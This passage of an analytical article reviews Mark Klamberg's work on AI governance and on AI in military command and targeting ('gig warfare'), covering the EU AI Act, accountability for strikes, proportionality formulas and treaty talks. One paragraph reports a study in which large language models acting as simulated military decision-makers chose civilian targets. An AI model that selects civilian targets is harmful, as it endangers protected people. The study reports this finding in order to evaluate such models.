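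They also suggested possible causes. Researchers could use a theory centred on power to examine the rivalry between the United States, China and the EU, and the EU's attempt to use its large market to set standards for everyone else. They could use a theory centred on interests to examine what states could gain by cooperating, or one centred on ideas to examine how ethical norms spread. The authors did not test these explanations against each other.

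#### Counting initiatives

The article also includes a count of AI initiatives from 2015 to 2021, taken from a Council of Europe inventory. National authorities launched 154 and international organisations 166. International organisations overtook national authorities as the main source in 2020.

The count shows that international organisations had become very active. It is poor evidence that they governed AI more than states did, since it treats a non-binding recommendation the same as a statute with fines. The totals also depend heavily on how "initiative" is defined. The same article cites an OECD database with more than 700 national AI policy initiatives from 60 countries and territories, over four times the Council of Europe's national figure.

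#### Justice and democracy

The philosophical half of the article applies the ideals of justice and democracy to how the rules are made and what results they have. Much of the debate about fairness concerned how a system treats individuals, for example when recruitment software favours men. The authors wanted more attention to how AI governance distributes gains and losses between groups and countries. If automation costs a call-centre worker her job while the profits go to a company abroad, an unbiased algorithm does not help her. A fair response may have to involve trade policy.

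On democracy, they pointed out that Google and an EU expert group had both declared that AI should not reinforce bias. The two statements may be nearly identical, but who issued them and with what authority can matter a great deal. The authors proposed no institution and did not say how much influence the public should have. They also criticised the ethical guidelines of bodies such as the OECD for listing transparency, participation and accountability without explaining how they relate.

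### AI governance since 2023

Later events have supported the description of AI governance as decentralised. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a global dialogue between governments, with the first meeting scheduled for Geneva in July 2026. The panel assesses evidence and the dialogue is for discussion, so neither can make binding rules. The United States opposed the panel's appointment in 2026, having already told the UN that it rejected centralised global control of AI. China proposed a new world organisation for cooperation on AI, to be based in Shanghai. This looks a lot like the choice between forums that the article led readers to expect, and the explanation based on power fits it best.

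The judgement that AI governance consists mostly of soft law is now less accurate for Europe. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Its bans on certain uses of AI took effect in February 2025. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone many of the rules for high-risk systems, which had been due to apply from August 2026.

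The Council of Europe opened its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024. The article had called this treaty regional, but the United States, Canada and Japan have signed it along with the EU and the United Kingdom. Signing alone does not bind a state to the treaty's duties. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three from members of the Council of Europe. It gives governments considerable freedom in how they deal with private companies.

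All three routes into law have been in use at the same time. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority reinterpreted the EU's 2016 privacy rules to temporarily stop ChatGPT from processing Italians' data. In 2024 the EU used an add-on, revising its old law on defective products to include software. A company selling an AI system in Europe may now have to comply with both laws and the AI Act, so it faces a practical risk of the kind of contradictions that researchers found in other regime complexes.

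The article was weaker at anticipating which kind of AI governments would want to regulate. Its examples were mostly systems built for one task, such as an Australian program that led the government to issue 400,000 mistaken welfare debts. After ChatGPT's release, much of the debate moved to general-purpose models, which can write a poem or a computer program and which other companies build into their products. The EU added separate duties for developers of these models while negotiating the AI Act. One can still classify these rules by the article's dimensions, but the dimensions do not distinguish between regulating a model and regulating its uses.

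### Doubts about international law

International law may not be the right tool for any of this. A treaty binds only the states that accept it, and the most advanced AI companies are concentrated in the United States and China. If either country stays out, a treaty will miss much of the industry. Negotiations also take years, and the authors warned that governance might always lag behind the technology. National measures can work faster. The United States, for example, has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022.

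But national measures do little to keep governments from racing to loosen their rules, as the authors feared. A government that fears losing ground to a rival needs some assurance that the rival will accept the same limits, which requires an agreement between them. Soft law can also be influential even though it isn't binding. In 2023 the OECD revised its non-binding definition of an AI system, and the drafters of both the AI Act and the Council of Europe convention then adopted very similar wording. International law is probably better at spreading common terms and standards than at restraining powerful states against their will.

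Klamberg's work on surveillance raises a different doubt, about whether an existing law will restrain anyone. He has not applied his warning about enabling laws to AI in general. Stockholm University lists no later title by him on civilian AI, and his 2022 test of ChatGPT was about student work. His most relevant later argument, from December 2024, again concerns the FRA. It responds to a Swedish government inquiry that had proposed looser surveillance rules for wartime. In his part of Klamberg and Wrange (2024), *Remissvar*, he objected to "technology-neutral" legislation that applied the same rules to enemy radar and civilians' internet traffic.

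Listening to an enemy's radar invades nobody's privacy, so detailed rules for it are a needless burden. Searching civilian communications for terrorists affects many innocent people and calls for strict rules. Klamberg argued that a single law for both would be too tight for one activity or too loose for the other, and that the government would keep amending it. One of his alternatives was one law for surveillance of foreign states and a stricter one for surveillance aimed at crime and terrorism.

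The same reasoning would count against a single set of rules for all AI, although he does not make that argument. The AI Act avoids part of the problem by imposing stricter duties on riskier uses, so a spam filter faces fewer requirements than software that screens job applicants. But it does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, and the Council of Europe convention also leaves out national defence.

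## AI in military command: the gig warfare article

Klamberg's own article on AI, *Regulatory Choices at the Advent of Gig Warfare*, deals with the military uses that the AI Act leaves out. It considers how international law could govern AI in command and control, meaning the people, procedures and systems through which an armed force gathers information, makes decisions and gives orders. The article appeared in the first 2024 issue of the *Journal of International Humanitarian Legal Studies*, though Stockholm University dates it to 2023, probably because it was published online first. *Regulating Wartime Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published in The Regulatory Review, an American publication on regulation, summarizes the article's argument and proposals.

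### Artillery by app

In the gig economy, an online platform matches customers with people who take on single tasks, such as a taxi ride or a delivery. Workers earn money for each "gig", as Frenken explains in a brief on platform work. "Gig warfare" appears to extend the comparison to soldiers, with software assigning each task to an available unit within reach. Klamberg's example, an Android application that Ukrainian forces developed to speed up artillery targeting, fits this reading.

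The application is almost certainly GIS Arta, which New America's *How Ukraine's “Uber for Artillery” is Leading the Software War Against Russia* (2023) describes in detail. Drones, radars, satellites and soldiers with phones supply the targets. Gun crews mark themselves as available, much as Uber drivers do. When a user selects a target, the program highlights the batteries within range and takes into account which ammunition is suitable. It may assign a mortar team to soldiers in the open, a heavier gun to a vehicle, or several guns in different places to the same target. The mission can be assigned as little as 30 to 45 seconds after the target is found.

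This speed helps Ukrainian crews fire and drive off before the Russians can hit back, which matters on stretches of the front where Russia has had twenty times as many guns. The program grew out of a ballistics calculator that an artillery officer, Yaroslav Sherstyuk, wrote in his spare time.

In GIS Arta, a person still chooses the target, and the algorithm mostly helps choose the gun. The choice of gun matters somewhat in law, because a heavier shell endangers more people near the target, but it matters much less than the choice of whom to attack. Other systems help select the targets themselves. Davit Khachatryan, writing for the Center for International Policy, gives the example of Gospel and Lavender, which Israeli analysts used to generate lists of targets.

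### From weapons to command systems

Most of the diplomacy on military AI has concerned lethal autonomous weapons systems. Klamberg finds the word "autonomous" misleading, because there are always people who control the weapon directly, supervise it or developed it. Their actions can be judged under the law, so he thinks such weapons may be compatible with IHL, the law of war.

His point is stronger on responsibility than on control. No one chooses who will set off a landmine, even though people designed it. The US Department of Defense calls weapons "autonomous" if they select and engage targets without further human intervention, and the term describes a real difference in what people do at the moment of attack.

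Klamberg's turn to command systems doesn't depend on winning that dispute. An army could have a human fire every weapon and still let software determine what that person sees. Suppose a program ranks 200 suspected enemy positions and an officer has time to examine ten. The officer makes real decisions about those ten, but the ranking has already determined which 190 nobody will examine. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not cover that program.

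Klamberg expects AI to make military decisions faster, cheaper and more accurate, and to let commanders handle more of them at once. He also thinks it could connect commanders with soldiers down to the lowest ranks and so reduce the "fog of war", the confusion that comes from poor information. Better information could also protect civilians. *Algorithms of war* (2023), on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), notes that commanders must use information from all available sources, and that software may help them find out where civilians are. But it warns that armies have made such promises about new technology before, and that these have not always come true.

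Among the risks, Klamberg lists danger to civilians, biased decisions and a loss of humanity in war. He also fears "riskless warfare", in which one side is so far ahead technically that it has little to lose by fighting. Speed could be a problem too. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) points out that people may rely on decision tools most when they are short of time and information. Officers may therefore be least likely to question AI in the uncertain conditions it is meant to help with.

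Later research has moved in the same direction as Klamberg's. A 2025 briefing from the Centre for Feminist Foreign Policy in Berlin concentrates on decision support systems, which analyse large amounts of data and recommend whom or what to target. In the Asser Institute's *Shifting the narrative*, Klaudia Klonowska, a legal researcher in The Hague, argues much as Klamberg does that technologies that are not weapons may affect an army's offensive capability as much as its weapons do. She adds in a 2025 interview with the institute that the systems armed forces build do not yet match the calls for human judgement, and that lawyers need to work with the developers.

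### Who answers for a bad strike

When an AI-supported strike kills the wrong people, the person at fault could be the programmer, the commander, the front-line operator or even a political leader. Klamberg worries that the operator will take the blame because they touched the system last, despite having no meaningful control over it.

Campaigners brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons around 2013. States have never agreed on a definition, but most versions require that a person understands roughly what the system will do, has enough time and information to judge the attack, and can stop it. An operator who gets twenty seconds for each recommendation, and a reprimand for rejecting too many, does not have this kind of control, and the superior who set the pace has more of it.

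Klamberg therefore suggests that disciplinary proceedings should focus on supervisors and others with real control over the system before turning to low-level operators. An operator who can see children on the video feed and fires anyway can still be held responsible, because they had enough control over the attack.

Criminal responsibility is harder to establish. Suppose the system labels an ambulance as a troop carrier, and both the operator and the colonel believe the label. Neither meant to attack an ambulance, so the ICC would probably have to acquit both of that war crime, even if the colonel had carelessly skipped tests that would have revealed the fault. The Rome Statute also makes commanders responsible for crimes by their forces that they should have known about and failed to prevent, but this requires a crime by a subordinate, and software cannot commit one. Disciplinary law can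 punish carelessness, so it may apply to supervisors whom a criminal court could not convict. The state may still owe compensation.

To find out who had control, investigators in any such proceeding would need records of what the system showed, for how long, and what the operator could have checked. Without these records, the operator's and the supervisor's accounts may be equally hard to disprove.

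In June 2024 Klamberg and the American law professor Ashley Deeks discussed whether AI companies, too, bear any legal responsibility for military use of their systems, according to the description of the podcast *Ashley Deeks and Mark Klamberg on AI and National Security* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2024). The question has since become more pressing. On a later Lawfare podcast, the political scientist Steve Feldstein discussed the heavy use of Maven, the American military's AI targeting system, in the Iran war, and who is accountable when a handful of American technology companies supply the targeting infrastructure. Lucy Suchman, a scholar of technology, extends the idea of meaningful human control from military operations to democratic government in her chapter of *Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025).

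### Programming the law of war

Klamberg sets out three ways to regulate military AI, which roughly match the joint article's categories of reinterpretation, add-on and new framework. He starts with the existing rules. According to The Regulatory Review, he claims that programmers can build distinction, proportionality and precaution into military AI, and that the first two could become a kind of formula. People would oversee the system's decisions and keep reassessing the formulas. He seems confident that this can work with that oversight in place.

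A hypothetical strike shows how much a formula could do. A drone follows a van to a warehouse in a town. The command system calculates a 90% probability that the van took shells to a mortar crew the day before. A strike on the warehouse would have a 95% chance of destroying the van's load and would kill four civilians on average. If the commander waits until the van is on the open road, the expected number of civilian deaths drops to 0.5, but the chance of destroying the load drops to 70% because the van may slip away.

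For distinction, software can compare the images and produce the 90% figure, but it cannot determine from that figure whether 90% is enough. The law requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but sets no percentage. The figure also concerns yesterday's journey. The van may be carrying bread today, so somebody has to decide whether it is still a military target.

For proportionality, software can model the blast and estimate how many people are nearby. It then has to compare their lives with a military advantage, and the two have no common unit. A programmer could supply one by stating how many civilian lives the load is worth. Call this number *V*. If the program simply subtracts expected deaths from expected gain, striking the warehouse comes out ahead when

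0.95*V* − 4 > 0.70*V* − 0.5

which is true when *V* is greater than 14. The program would therefore recommend the warehouse only if somebody had told it that a vanload of shells was worth more than 14 civilian lives. IHL does not contain this number, and no sensor can measure it. It also changes from day to day, since the shells matter more on the eve of an offensive than to a mortar crew that is about to retreat. And the sum only compares two ways of attacking. The commander must still ask whether four deaths would be excessive in the first place.

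In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany (2025) raises a different objection, which would apply even to a perfect formula. The law of war permits force against lawful targets but does not require it, and Shany argues that the capacity to go beyond the strict letter of the law is central to regulating war. A soldier who may lawfully shoot a sleeping enemy can also decide to let him sleep. A machine that had learned only the legal limits would have no basis for sparing him.

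The software might also fail to follow the rules it was given. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* tested large language models as decision-makers in simulated conflicts lasting several turns. It measured how often they chose civilian targets, how often they chose sites with both civilian and military uses, and how many civilian casualties they would accept. All the models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, chose some civilian targets. They were general-purpose models, not built for military use, and newer ones may do better. But the results suggest that an army would have to check how a model behaves in long scenarios, not just whether it can recite the law.

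The best reply on Klamberg's behalf is that commanders already weigh lives against military advantage, often when they are tired and with worse estimates than a computer could give them. A number in a program is at least visible, so a lawyer can challenge it before the attack. Armies have long used such numbers. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American commanders needed the defence secretary's approval for any air strike expected to kill more than 30 civilians. This threshold determined who had to consider a strike, not whether it was lawful, and software could apply such a threshold very reliably.

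The same case shows the weak point in relying on oversight. The defence secretary reportedly approved all of the more than 50 strikes that commanders sent him. A formula may be useful for sending hard cases to a person, but only if that person sometimes says no. Klamberg's proposal is convincing for the measurable parts of the law, such as estimating a blast or checking a list of protected buildings, but much less so for judging whether civilian harm is "excessive".

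### Rules of engagement

Klamberg next proposes adding constraints on AI to the rules of engagement, the orders in which an armed force tells its members when and how they may use force. These rules may be stricter than IHL, for political or tactical reasons, but they cannot authorise anything IHL forbids. He suggests that programmers write the rules into military AI, which would then permit or block the use of a weapon accordingly, and that this "ethical programming" could itself become part of the rules.

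Such a rule might allow the system to propose vehicles as targets but never individuals, make a recommendation expire after ten minutes, or require a colonel's approval for any strike within 300 metres of a dwelling. A program can follow such rules much more easily than it can decide what is excessive. They also partly meet Shany's objection, because a government can order more restraint than the law requires, although they can only provide for mercy in situations that somebody thought of in advance.

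Other specialists have reached similar conclusions. The Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a post from the law of war centre at the US military academy at West Point, argues that international law gives no specific guidance on military AI and that rules of engagement can help apply that law. The Asser Institute's *DILEMA-ELSA Lab Workshop on Rules of Engagement for Military AI* (2024) announced a closed expert meeting on the subject for that November and recommended rules of engagement for their flexibility.

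That flexibility is also the main drawback. A government can quickly loosen its rules of engagement, and it usually keeps the details secret, so its enemies and the public cannot tell whether it follows them. The rules also bind only the army or alliance that issues them. As international regulation this is a modest step, though a state could take it immediately without anyone else's agreement.

Klamberg has continued to work on the idea. Washington and Lee University's *International Scholar to Address AI, Gig Warfare, and Killer Robots* announced that he would lecture on Wednesday 19 February, probably in 2025, on how rules of engagement might serve as a "coordinating mechanism" in modern conflicts and what AI would mean under different systems of command. This suggests a second use for rules of engagement in gig warfare. If scattered units take their tasks from an app, common rules could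 keep their conduct consistent when no single commander is watching all of them.

### A treaty, a ban and the negotiations

Klamberg's most ambitious proposal is a new framework, such as an arms control or trade regime that would prohibit making or selling certain systems. He insists that voluntary promises are not enough. In 2022, Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers pledged not to weaponise their general-purpose robots, but said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence. Klamberg thinks such pledges leave companies that work with the US Department of Defense too much freedom, and he calls for a binding treaty between states. He is more doubtful about detailed regulations on AI warfare from international bodies, which he fears would come too slowly and fail to cover later developments.

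The "abolitionists", who want to ban military AI outright, would go much further. GIGA (2026), a paper from a research institute in Hamburg, gives them a strong argument by finding that autonomous weapons used in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants in complex urban surroundings. No treaty deals specifically with these weapons, but the paper overstates the problem when it describes a "regulatory vacuum", because IHL applies to every weapon.

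A narrower prohibition could meet part of the abolitionists' concern. The notice for Klamberg's lecture lists export restrictions and a ban on autonomous weapons in densely populated areas as possible approaches, without indicating whether he supports them. The ban would apply where mistakes are most likely to kill civilians. It would still allow systems that shoot down missiles approaching a warship, where there may be no civilians for miles and no time for a human decision. Abolitionists can answer that armies fight in cities because their enemies are there, and will not do so without their best weapons. The ban would also not satisfy those who object to any machine deciding to kill a person, however few bystanders are nearby.

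States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers, where they decide by consensus and one government can block an agreement. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on these weapons, and Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. At a debate in May 2025, the Austrian ambassador Aloisia Wörgetter pressed for a legally binding instrument by 2026, as Digital Watch's *Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) records. The expert group under the convention was to report to a review conference in November 2026.

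Some proposals are more modest. Alexander Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wants states at least to be open about their positions, which would make them easier to coordinate. heise online's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report on the struggle over rules for AI in war, mentions hopes for a shared database of incidents. It also quotes the political scientist Denise Garcia, who wants states to outlaw AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons.

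None of the talks on autonomous weapons would settle how AI is used in command systems, which Klamberg considers the more important subject. The UN has begun to address it separately. On 24 December 2024 the General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/239, which affirms that IHL applies at every stage of military AI, from design to use. The resolution also calls for safeguards to keep human judgement and control central, as Khachatryan explains. It covers targeting programs as well as robots, but it is not binding.

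Arms control would be especially hard to extend to such programs. Inspectors can count missiles, and customs officers can stop a shipment of drones, but GIS Arta began as one officer's spare-time project and runs on ordinary phones. GIGA argues that traditional arms control is obsolete because autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, grow out of civilian AI. That goes too far for large weapons and advanced chips, which governments can still track, but it is hard to see how an export ban could stop the software in Klamberg's example. Binding rules on how armies test, use and keep records of these systems look more promising than a ban on having them.

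In June 2024 the podcast's hosts mentioned a forthcoming publication by Klamberg on military AI, but his university's publication list still included none on the subject in 2026.
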